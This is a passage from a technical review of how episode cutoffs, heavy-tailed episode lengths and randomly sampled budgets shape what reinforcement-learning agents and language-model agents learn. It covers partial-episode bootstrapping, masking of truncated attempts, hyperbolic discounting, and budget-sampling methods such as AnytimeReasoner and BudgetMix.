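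The correction is only as good as the value estimates, which come from episodes in which the agent reached the same state with steps remaining. If a charging station is 500 steps from the only starting point and every episode lasts 200 steps, no estimate will ever include it. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states widely. If a task never ends, γ must also be below 1 to keep the values finite. If episodes last 100 steps and the agent's inputs include the step number, the correction needs an estimate for step 101, which the agent has never encountered.

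### Cutoffs in robot-learning software

The correction is appropriate only if the limit isn't part of the task. According to *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the library of that name, truncating a race over a set number of laps at the finish teaches the agent to drive as if the race would continue. The agent would presumably spare its tyres on the last lap. By default, the library treats reaching its time limit as a truncation.

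*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between a time limit and a true end the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning, because replacing the last state's value with zero corrupts the updates near every time limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which an algorithm bootstraps after a true end and learns to expect reward that can never arrive. If falling ends the episode, a robot trained this way would have less reason to avoid it.

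The software also has to handle a third case. Algorithms usually collect data in batches of fixed size, and a batch may stop in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up these calculations on graphics processors, separates the three cases as follows:

| What happens after the step | Future value in the target | Next step in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | zero | start of a new episode |
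| A time limit cuts the episode off | estimate for the state at the cutoff | start of a new episode |
| The batch is full | estimate for the next state | same episode, in the next batch |

The case in the middle row is easy to implement incorrectly. When the time limit expires, many simulators reset the robot at once and return an observation of its new starting position. An algorithm that bootstraps from this observation adds the value of the wrong state. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) changed their simulator's interface so that it also returns the last observation before the reset.

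Sabatini and colleagues use Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and reuses them many times. If the buffer held the estimated value at each cutoff, that estimate would become outdated as the policy improved. They therefore store the state and recalculate its value at every use. Their version matched PPO on seven legged robots, which earlier versions had failed to do with unmodified rewards. But they also changed the range of the robots' actions, the initial exploration and the number of steps in each target, and they report no result for the cutoff correction alone.

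Pardo and colleagues had isolated the effect in a much smaller task, a grid with a limit of 200 steps. Without the correction, larger replay buffers made learning much worse, because they held cutoffs from early in training, when the agent ran out of time more often than it would under its current policy. The correction made learning faster, and buffer size then made almost no difference.

Some researchers avoid bootstrapping by running the simulation for longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends each episode past its nominal limit until the discounted reward left out is below a chosen tolerance. If rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is 1, this takes 459 extra steps. The method doesn't depend on the accuracy of a value estimate, but it makes the simulation of a 1,000-step episode nearly 50% longer.

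Cutoffs can also distort the evaluation of a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in recordings of robot arms. An evaluator who assumes that a robot that ran out of time would never have reached its goal underestimates the policy's performance. Bootstrapping reduces this bias too.

### Language models that run out of turns

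Partial-episode bootstrapping needs a value function, which many methods for training language models lack. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same question several times. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If an attempt hits the token or turn limit, the algorithm has no estimate of the reward it would have earned by continuing. The attempt usually gets a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer.

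Counting cutoffs as failures can teach a model to hurry even when γ is 1, a setting that *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also describes as common practice for language models. Suppose a quick method gives the right answer 40% of the time, and a slow method would give it 60% of the time if it could always finish, but half of its attempts run over the limit. The slow method then scores only 30%, and the model learns to use the quick one.

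Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, observed this with a model that searches large images for small details by zooming in over several turns. They allowed six turns in training, and more than 20% of early attempts hit a limit. When those attempts earned zero reward, the model learned to answer early. They then masked those attempts by setting their advantage to zero, so that they neither encouraged nor discouraged anything. Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 32.2% to 44.4%, and the average number of turns in a correct attempt rose from 3.0 to 5.5. In testing, the model trained with masking kept improving as the limit was raised from 4 turns to 32. About 14% of its correct answers to hard questions took eight turns or more, compared with 1% without masking.

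The training limit still mattered. Lai and colleagues write in their introduction that cutting the limit from 16 turns to 6 had a negligible effect on accuracy and shortened training from ten days to about three. But in their appendix, a model trained with six turns levelled off after about 150 training steps, while one trained with twelve learned more slowly but reached higher accuracy.

Masking also differs from bootstrapping because it discards the attempt instead of estimating how it would have continued. It still slightly favours finishing in time. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, 8 are wrong and 4 hit the limit. Lai and colleagues count the cut-off attempts as zeros in the group's average, which is then 0.25. Before division by the standard deviation, the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The twelve finished attempts therefore have an average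 advantage of about +0.08, while the unfinished ones have zero. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) and *ScienceIDE* (2026) keep cut-off attempts in the average in the same way.

Masking has spread widely since *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, reported that it made training more stable and improved results. *DAPO* argues that a penalty for exceeding the length limit can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. *DeepSWE Preview*, a programming agent, masks attempts that reach the maximum context or number of steps or take more than 20 minutes. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* recipe enables a similar filter for programming tasks of up to 200 turns.

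Not all the evidence favours exempting cut-off answers from a penalty. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that penalising them made the model use fewer tokens without harming its ability to improve in later stages with longer limits. In the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply. Since unfinished answers score zero, this can only happen if the model finishes more often, so the early gain came from keeping to the limit and not from better reasoning.

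The right choice depends on why attempts run over. Masking correctly favours the slow method in the example if it would have reached the right answer 60% of the time. But if its unfinished attempts were going in circles, its true success rate is 30%, and masking overrates it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tries to separate these cases by masking a cut-off response only if it meets further conditions, such as not repeating itself. With every cut-off response masked, performance rose quickly at first, then declined. Selective masking was more stable and ended with higher performance.

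If most attempts hit the limit, masking leaves little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good attempts were too long, so the filter discarded most of each batch. The reward stopped improving, with no error message. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

Some designers make the limit part of the task. In *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), an agent that uses up its turns without submitting an answer gets a reward of −1, so that it learns when to stop searching. But designers don't always keep the same limit after training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a programming agent has 60 turns per attempt in training and 150 in the evaluation, so a habit of finishing before turn 60 would leave much of the larger allowance unused.

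Limits at test time can also obscure what a model has learned. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with the simpler method of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. The models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers, and on unfamiliar types of problem the 4,352-token cap cut off 20% to 55% of their answers. The paper scores these as wrong and draws no conclusions from that part of the comparison.

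The closest equivalent of partial-episode bootstrapping for language models is in *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance. This method trains a value function and pauses each response after a window of 8,000 tokens, updates the policy, and continues the response in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens. At the pause, it assumes that the next token would leave the estimated value unchanged. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, the last token before the pause gets an advantage of zero, so stopping there neither rewards nor penalizes the model. The value function learns only from finished responses. The pause at 8,000 tokens gives the model no incentive to finish sooner, but the maximum of 24,000 still can, because a response cut off there has no final answer and earns no reward for being correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the method matched ordinary PPO with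 60% less training time.

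## Do heavy-tailed episode lengths teach hyperbolic discounting?

An agent that discounts hyperbolically gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. The weight falls by a smaller percentage with each further step, whereas exponential discounting reduces it by the same percentage every step. Fedus and colleagues cite evidence of hyperbolic discounting in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Heavy-tailed episode lengths can produce exactly this curve, measured from the start of an episode. But hyperbolic discounting is best known for making people abandon their plans, as in the gym example, and random endings alone give an agent no reason to do that.

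### A stopping rate that the agent doesn't know

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered someone who may lose a promised reward before receiving it. If the risk has a known, constant rate, they should discount exponentially. If the rate is constant but unknown, they should average the discount over all possible rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest in line with the borrower's risk of default. A lender who doesn't know that risk should weight each possible rate by its probability.

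For episodes, suppose that the training program draws a stopping rate λ at the start and keeps it until the reset. The chance of surviving one step is e^(−λ), so the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). If λ comes from an exponential distribution with mean k, its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The agent can't see λ, so from its point of view the chance of surviving t steps is the average

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

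where the integrals run from 0 to infinity. An episode reaches step h by surviving h − 1 steps, so S(h) = 1/[1 + k(h − 1)]. With k = 0.05, half of all episodes reach step 21, a tenth reach step 181 and one in a hundred reaches step 1,981.

Other distributions of λ give other curves. The table compares four of them, all with an average rate of 0.05:

| Stopping rate λ | Survive 20 steps | Survive 100 steps | Survive 1,000 steps | Mean length |
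|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 37% | 0.7% | almost none | 20.5 |
| Exponential | 50% | 17% | 2.0% | infinite |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.1 | 43% | 10% | 1.0% | infinite |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 44% | 8% | 0.15% | 40.5 |

If each episode's stopping rate is drawn uniformly and then held constant, the hazard falls over time, as in any mixture of constant rates. But if the episode's length is drawn uniformly, the hazard rises.

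### The infinite mean

An episode with stopping rate λ lasts about 1/λ steps on average. The exponential and uniform distributions of λ make rates near zero likely enough that the mean episode length is infinite. Sozou's curve therefore falls outside the analysis of Mandal and colleagues, who allow polynomial tails that fall faster than 1/h but require a finite mean length.

The mean episode length becomes finite if λ follows a gamma distribution with shape above 1 instead of an exponential distribution. According to *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005), Sozou modelled the uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as the case with shape 1. For shape a and scale θ, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + θt)^a. The Beta mixture with a mean of 100 steps is close to the case with shape 2.

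A cap on episode length also makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. With k = 0.05, a cap of 1,000 steps gives a mean of 79 steps and a cap of a million gives 217. Skalse and Abate keep the hyperbolic curve but, for most of their results, assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

### Two meanings of hyperbolic discounting

Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now. If the stranger offers the same sums in 365 and 366 days, many would wait the extra day. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss a different case from O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, they tend to change their minds and put the paperwork off.

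Researchers call both patterns hyperbolic discounting. In the stranger's case, a person compares two pairs of dates at one time. In the tax case, the person's preference between the same two dates changes as the dates approach. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's argument explains the first pattern but not the second.

For example, suppose an agent in episodes with k = 0.05 can earn 10 points at step 70 or 14 points at step 90, and can switch between the two at any time before step 70. At step 1, the 10 points are worth 10 × S(70) = 2.25 and the 14 points are worth 14 × S(90) = 2.57, so it starts out pursuing the 14 points. Its choice at step 60 depends on how it treats the 59 steps it has survived.

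At step 60, an updating agent takes the 59 steps it has survived as evidence that its stopping rate λ is low. By Bayes' rule, its belief about λ is still an exponential distribution, but the mean has fallen from 1/20 to 1/79. Its discount curve is therefore still a hyperbola, now with k = 1/79. A restarting agent ignores the evidence and uses k = 1/20 again. A third agent updates its estimate of λ but treats that estimate as certain, so it discounts exponentially at the rate it currently estimates.

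| Agent | 10 points against 14, at step 1 | 10 points against 14, at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 2.25 against 2.57 | 8.88 against 10.15 |
| Restarting | 2.25 against 2.57 | 6.67 against 5.60 |
| Certain of its current estimate | 0.32 against 0.16 | 8.81 against 9.58 |

The updating agent stays with the 14 points. The restarting agent is indifferent at step 40 and prefers the 10 points from step 41 onwards. Because of this switch, it averages 2.25 points per episode, about an eighth less than the updating agent's 2.57.

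Dasgupta and Maskin go further and claim that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of the tax story. In their account, as April 1 approaches and the task has not gone away, the estimated risk falls, so the person should become even more determined not to postpone it. This is true only of the absolute gap in value. For the updating agent, the advantage of the 14 points grows from 0.32 to 1.27 between steps 1 and 60, but it remains 14% of the value of the 10 points. Survival raises both values by the same factor, so the agent's ranking can't change before step 70. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that preferences would stay the same if the hazard simply fell with time, and an unknown λ produces the same survival function as a falling hazard. The reversal they predict occurs in the agent that treats its current estimate as certain, which prefers the 10 points at first and the 14 points from step 41.

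### Agents that foresee their own reversal

Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy for agents with non-exponential discounting: resolute, naïve and sophisticated. A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start. A naïve agent restarts the discount curve in each state and assumes it will carry out whatever plan now looks best. A sophisticated agent also restarts the curve, but takes into account how its preferences will change later. In their gym example, the resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, the naïve agent buys it and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never buys it.

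The updating agent behaves like a resolute one, although it reaches its choices by revising its beliefs. The restarting agent is naïve. A sophisticated version would predict at step 1 that it will later switch to the 10 points, and would give up to 0.32 points to remove that option. Dasgupta and Maskin cite similar behavior in savers who put money into Christmas accounts they can't easily draw on, and in pigeons that learned to commit themselves to the patient choice.

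Whether an agent can be resolute depends partly on what it observes. Skalse and Abate prove that every task with a bounded length has a naïve policy and a sophisticated policy that depend only on the current state. In some tasks, no resolute policy can depend only on the current state, because the right action in a state depends on when the agent reaches it.

### Reversals without an unknown stopping rate

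Dasgupta and Maskin offer their own explanation of the tax story, in which the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can wait at a raspberry bush or at a blackberry bush, whose fruit is worth more but usually ripens later. Either crop may ripen early, and crows may eat the fruit first. As time passes with neither crop ripe, early ripening becomes less likely for both. This lowers the value of the blackberries more, because they are worth more and the bird still has longer to wait for them.

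Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 points and normally ripen at time 70, while the blackberries are worth 14 and normally ripen at time 90. The crows arrive at a constant rate of 2% per unit of time, and each crop has a 0.5% chance per unit of time of ripening early. Under Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the blackberries are worth 4.19 points at the start and the raspberries 3.49. From about time 62 the raspberries are worth more, and at time 70 they are worth 10 points and the blackberries 9.72.

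The bird gains by changing its mind because it has learned that neither crop has ripened. The hazard is constant, so such a reversal can appear even under geometric episode lengths if rewards arrive at uncertain times. An experimenter who sees a trained agent switch to an earlier reward therefore has to rule out uncertain arrival times before attributing the switch to heavy-tailed lengths. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution fitted such urges to typical situations, and that these urges mislead animals and people when the timing is unusual.

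### Agents that received the curve ready-made

Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically. Most learning algorithms pass value back from each step to the one before with a constant factor, which works only for exponential discounting. The researchers got around this by writing the hyperbola as a weighted average of exponentials:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) γ^t dγ

with γ running from 0 to 1. For k = 0.05, the weights are 20γ^19, so most of the weight falls on discount factors near 1. The agent learns a separate value for each of a limited set of discount factors and adds them up with these weights.

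The first test was a small task called Pathworld, where the agent makes one choice among several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives i points at the end. In the evaluation, the program drew a hidden stopping rate for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, so the true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 tie for the highest value, 2.22 points. The agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002 across the paths, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount factor.

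A large error in the values need not lead to a bad choice. As Fedus and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with γ = 0.975 picks a best path even though it misjudges the values of the others. If it had to choose between path 2 and path 9, it would wrongly choose path 2, because it would value path 2 at 1.81 points and path 9 at 1.16, when they are actually worth 1.67 and 1.78.

The researchers also gave the agent wrong values of k. The error was 0.493 with k = 0.1, 0.814 with k = 0.025 and 1.281 with k = 0.2. They conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more reliable than exponential discounting even when k is wrong. All three values did beat most of the single discount factors they tried, which had errors from 1.461 to 2.809, but only k = 0.1 beat the best one. The agents' choices support the conclusion even less. An agent with k = 0.2 would take path 2 and give up a quarter of the available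 reward, while one with γ = 0.975 would lose nothing. When the hidden stopping rate came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the agent with γ = 0.975.

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent that normally uses one discount factor, and tested it on 19 Atari games with three runs per game. The hyperbolic version did better than standard Rainbow on 14 of them. To find out why, they trained another version that learned values for many discount factors but chose its actions with only one. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The improvement therefore came from learning about several time horizons at once, which probably helps the network represent the game more usefully. Choosing actions hyperbolically added no measurable benefit, which is unsurprising because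 these games do not draw a hidden stopping rate for each episode.

None of these agents learned its discount curve from episodes that ended at random. In Pathworld, the researchers supplied the curve and trained the agent without any stopping risk, adding the risk only in the evaluation. The agent also makes just one choice, at the start, so an updating agent and a restarting one would behave the same way. The Atari agent chose repeatedly and measured each delay from the current moment with the same k, so it was a restarting agent. To update, it would have to change the weights to (20 + t)γ^(19 + t) after surviving t steps, and its value estimates would have to account for a policy that changes with time.

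### What random endings would teach

An agent that learns from sampled endings gets the updating agent's preferences without doing any Bayesian calculation. Suppose that it averages the rewards it received after step 60. Only the episodes that reached step 60 enter this average, and about 89% of them reach step 70 and 72% reach step 90. The agent therefore values the two rewards at about 8.9 and 10.1 points and keeps going for the 14. An algorithm that passes value back one step at a time gets the same result, and so does the one that Mandal and colleagues designed for unknown length distributions. (With partial-episode bootstrapping, the endings would have no effect on either value.)

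An agent without a clock can still look like a restarting one. Suppose that during training it is repeatedly offered 10 points in 10 steps or 14 points in 30 steps, always within the first 20 steps of an episode. The 10 points are the better choice at all of those steps, so it learns to take them. If an experimenter makes the same offer at step 60, where the 14 points are better, the agent can't tell that anything has changed and takes the 10. An agent that can count steps might do the same if it never had the offer at later steps in training. Both agents are extending a habit that was right early in the episode, and training them with the offer at a different range of steps could change that habit.

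A direct test would be to train agents with hidden stopping rates and γ = 1, let them choose between the rewards at steps 70 and 90, and allow them to switch on the way. If the heavy-tailed endings determine their preferences, agents with enough practice should stay with the later reward. The test would need many episodes, because only a quarter of episodes reach step 60. It should also include agents trained with geometric episode lengths, to show whether any switching comes from the length distribution or from the learning algorithm.

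### Inferring the curve from choices

Schultheis and colleagues derive a version of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the best policy under any discount function. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is the continuous-time counterpart of working backwards from the end. They also give a method for estimating the parameters of an agent's discount function from its decisions.

Such estimates are harder when the observer doesn't know what the agent finds rewarding. Skalse and Abate study agents that usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes. They prove that, in nearly any task of bounded length, observing such an agent does not reveal enough about its rewards to predict how it would act with a different discount function. The result holds whenever the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For any set of rewards, another set produces exactly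 the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the other discount function. An experimenter measuring what a training distribution has taught should therefore fix the rewards and vary only the delays and the current step.

### What people learn from waiting times

People adjust their patience to a distribution they can learn only from experience. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. In each trial, participants could wait an unknown time for 15 cents, or give up at any moment, take one cent and start again after a two-second pause. Each session lasted ten minutes, so waiting too long reduced their earnings.

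Half of the participants faced uniform waits between 0 and 12 seconds. The other half faced heavy-tailed waits, half of which were under 3.6 seconds and a quarter between 15.9 and 90 seconds. With uniform waits, the best strategy was never to give up, because the reward became more likely with every second. Participants with heavy-tailed waits did best to give up after roughly two seconds, because a reward that had not come by then would probably take a long time.

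The hazard in this experiment is the chance that the reward arrives. When waits are heavy-tailed, that chance falls as time passes, so people should become less patient. Heavy-tailed episodes should have the opposite effect on agents, because the risk of the episode ending falls and waiting becomes more worthwhile.

McGuire and Kable measured willingness to wait on a scale from 0 to 11 seconds. The median was 9.73 for the uniform group and 3.34 for the heavy-tailed group, and the difference began to appear within about the first minute. Many participants with heavy-tailed waits started to wait and then gave up, which was the best strategy even though it looks like a failure of self-control. They did not learn it perfectly. Several stayed patient throughout, and the group's median earnings were $7.29 out of a possible $11.25 or so, compared with $10.69 for the uniform group. McGuire and Kable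 suggest that the best strategy was harder to learn with heavy-tailed waits because participants could give up too late as well as too early. They reported further experiments with the same general result in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012).

Differences in pay could produce a similar pattern. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* reports that participants were about three times as likely to quit at any given moment with heavy-tailed waits as with uniform ones. It attributes this to the higher reward rate in the heavy-tailed condition, which meant participants gave up more reward for each second they waited. That explanation is less likely for McGuire and Kable's result, because they chose their two distributions so that the best strategy earned about the same under both.

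## What do randomly sampled budgets teach language-model agents?

Participants in McGuire and Kable's experiment could learn how long rewards took only by waiting for them. A language model can also be told in its prompt how many tokens or turns remain. A designer who samples interaction budgets at random therefore has to decide whether to reveal them in the prompt. The same distribution of budgets should teach an agent different habits depending on whether it can see its budget.

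### Told, interrupted and inferred limits

In the told regime, the prompt states the budget. In the interrupted regime, the program stops the model without warning. In the inferred regime, the model acts on its own estimate of the limit, which may be wrong.

Suppose again that a model can choose between a quick method and a slow one. The quick method takes 2,000 tokens and is right 40% of the time. The slow one now takes 5,000 tokens, is right 70% of the time, and produces nothing before it finishes. The model can also use the quick method first and then replace its answer with the slow one, which takes 7,000 tokens in all. If the budget is 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 tokens, the chance of a right answer is as follows:

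| How the budget is drawn | Quick only | Slow only | Quick, then slow | Best method for each stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally likely | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| Probability proportional to size | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Always 8,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model that is told its budget uses the quick method when it has 2,000 or 4,000 tokens and the slow one when it has 6,000 or 8,000. Training on short budgets gives it no incentive to hurry when it has 8,000 tokens. The distribution of budgets affects only how much practice it gets with each one, as with an agent that sees the remaining time.

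A model that the program may interrupt needs one plan for all budgets. In this example, it should write a quick answer and then try to improve it. The value of the improvement depends on the survival function, just as the value of a metre walked late in the episode does for the walking robot.

In the inferred regime, a model that estimates its budget correctly does as well as one that is told its budget. If it has 8,000 tokens but acts as though it had 4,000, it uses the quick method and is right 40% of the time instead of 70%. If it has 4,000 but acts as though it had 8,000, it starts the slow method, and the program stops it before that method has produced anything.

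### An answer on demand

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnytimeReasoner, a method for training models for the interrupted regime. It lets a model think for up to 8,000 tokens. It then cuts copies of the thinking at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and makes the model answer from each copy in at most 128 tokens. A program checks whether the answers are right.

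For each attempt, the method scores the answers at all four cutoffs and weights each score by the probability of that budget, instead of drawing one budget at random. The expected reward is the same as with a random draw, but without the noise from sampling budgets.

Suppose a model's answer is wrong at first, becomes right by budget b, and stays right. The attempt then earns a point for each budget of b or more, weighted by that budget's probability, so its total score is the probability that the sampled budget is at least b, which is the survival function. Qi and colleagues compared three budget distributions. In the linear one, probability is proportional to the budget, so the four budgets have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

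| Answer first right by | Uniform | Linear | Maximum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |

Under both random distributions, the hazard rises from one cutoff to the next. With uniform sampling it is 25% at the first cutoff, then 33%, 50% and 100%. With linear sampling it is 10%, 22%, 43% and 100%. The hazard is zero between cutoffs, so an answer the model finds after 2,100 tokens earns as much as one it finds after 3,900.

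The four scores also help to show which stretches of thinking deserve credit. For each stretch, the method adds up the weighted scores at all later cutoffs and subtracts a prediction based on the scores at earlier ones. Suppose that the answer is wrong at 2,000 tokens and right from 4,000 on, that sampling is uniform, and that each earlier score counts half as much as the one after it. The stretch from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, in which the model found the answer, then gets a credit of 0.75. The next stretch gets 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17, and the last gets about 0.04. Earlier scores predict little near the start of an attempt, so there the method relies more on the average result of eight attempts at the same question.

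### How much of the gain came from sampling

Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 40,315 mathematics problems. Their baseline was a corrected version of GRPO that rewards only the answer at the full 8,000 tokens. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems at 32 budgets spaced 250 tokens apart. The table gives averages over the five sets.

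| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, maximum only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, linear | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, uniform | 52.5% | 46.0% |

In the paper's plots of accuracy against budget, the uniform version does best at small budgets, and the three versions converge at large ones. Averaged over all budgets, the uniform version beats GRPO by 3.0 points. The maximum-only version, which doesn't reward the thinking for producing an early answer, beats GRPO by 1.9 points, so sampling budgets for the thinking accounts for the other 1.1. That gain appears in all five test sets, ranging from 0.2 to 1.8 points. At 8,000 tokens, the uniform version scores 0.2 points below the maximum-only one, a difference too small to mean much.

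Even the maximum-only version involves some sampling. AnytimeReasoner trains the final answers separately from the thinking, and all three versions practise answering from all four cutoffs equally often. When the researchers added only this practice to GRPO, accuracy clearly improved, especially when averaged over the four training budgets. Part of the benefit therefore comes from learning to answer from unfinished thinking, which doesn't require the model to think differently.

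Another experiment used linear weights and changed only the reward for the thinking in GRPO. Accuracy improved at 8,000 tokens and on average over the four budgets, and the model thought for clearly less time even when it had all 8,000 tokens. This is what the interrupted regime should teach, because the model cannot tell whether its budget is large or small.

Qi and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for length from the reward for a right answer. The penalty shortened the thinking too, but it reduced accuracy and made training unstable. Under one version of the penalty, a right answer earns 0.9 after 4,000 tokens of thinking and 0.8 after 8,000, so a model that already has the answer loses reward by checking it. With sampled budgets, checking lowers the reward only if it leads the model to a worse answer.

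The paper also argues that training for all budgets should improve accuracy at the largest one, because the average score over the budgets can't exceed the score at the full budget if a model always gives the best answer available. The conclusion doesn't follow from this bound. Suppose the slow method took 7,000 tokens instead of 5,000, leaving no room for the quick method. Under uniform sampling, the slow method would score an average of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and the quick one 0.40. Training would favour the quick method and reduce accuracy at 8,000 tokens from 70% to 40%. The results at 8,000 tokens suggest that few of the test problems involved such a conflict.

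The researchers repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over the four budgets improved by up to about 5 points. Accuracy at 8,000 tokens was above the baseline for most of training but varied a lot.

### Training with a single turn limit

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied the told regime. Their agents work in turns, each made up of an action and the environment's response. Before every action, the prompt includes the maximum number of turns, the number completed and the number remaining.

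The main tests used four tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent finds its way across a map in up to 70 turns. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program and revises it after seeing the test results, in up to 10 turns. In BFCL, it calls software tools in up to 24 turns, and in InterCode-SQL, it queries a database in up to 10. Zhu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with three algorithms: GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

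The table shows Pass@8 for the larger model trained with GRPO, which is the percentage of tasks the model solves at least once in eight attempts. "Fixed" means training with the full turn limit only, and "mixed" means training with BudgetMix, the paper's method of sampling turn limits.

| Task | 25% of the turns: untrained | Fixed | Mixed | All turns: untrained | Fixed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
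| FrozenLake | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

Training with the full limit raised scores at that limit by 7 to 20 points, but at a quarter of the limit it lowered them on all four tasks. With the smaller model, the same training lowered scores on three tasks and made no difference on the fourth. The short limits make some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but not the programming and database tasks, where a single correct submission is enough.

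To find the reason, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones, but it did better in about two-thirds of cases after a deliberately introduced error. After such an error in DeepCoder-MT, it solved 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Its advantage also grew later in the episode. During training, the average reward for a whole DeepCoder-MT episode rose by 0.33, while the measured quality of individual actions fell by 0.10.

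A fixed limit with no discount explains this pattern well. If an agent always has ten turns, success on the ninth earns the same reward as success on the second. A poor first program doesn't reduce the reward if the agent repairs it in time. Training then rewards recovering from mistakes but does little to discourage making them. When the limit drops to two or three turns, the agent has no time for repairs.

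Two features of the measurements complicate this account. In FrozenLake, the researchers scored actions with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a detour counts as a mistake even when the agent has enough turns left to take it. GRPO in this study gives no reward for speed, so part of the apparent decline in quality may be indifference to delay. The second feature is the use of Pass@8, which counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. A model that solves each task in 10% of its attempts scores 57, while one that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 40, even though its attempts succeed four times as often. The scores at short limits therefore don't show that a single attempt by the trained model is worse.

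### Changing only the distribution of turn limits

BudgetMix changes only the turn limit and keeps the model, the reward and the algorithm's settings the same. For each task, it calculates 10%, 20%, up to 100% of the full limit, rounds each up to a whole turn, and picks one with equal probability. A task with a full limit of 24 turns gets a limit of 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22 or 24. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. Unlike in a length curriculum, the distribution of limits stays the same throughout training.

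With GRPO and GiGPO, all 16 attempts at a task in the same batch share one turn limit. Otherwise, an attempt might beat the group's average just because it had more turns. GiGPO also compares actions taken in the same situation, and BudgetMix requires the number of remaining turns to match in these comparisons. Without this requirement, the algorithm would treat a position with one turn left as equivalent to the same position with nine turns left, which is the aliasing problem that Pardo and colleagues described.

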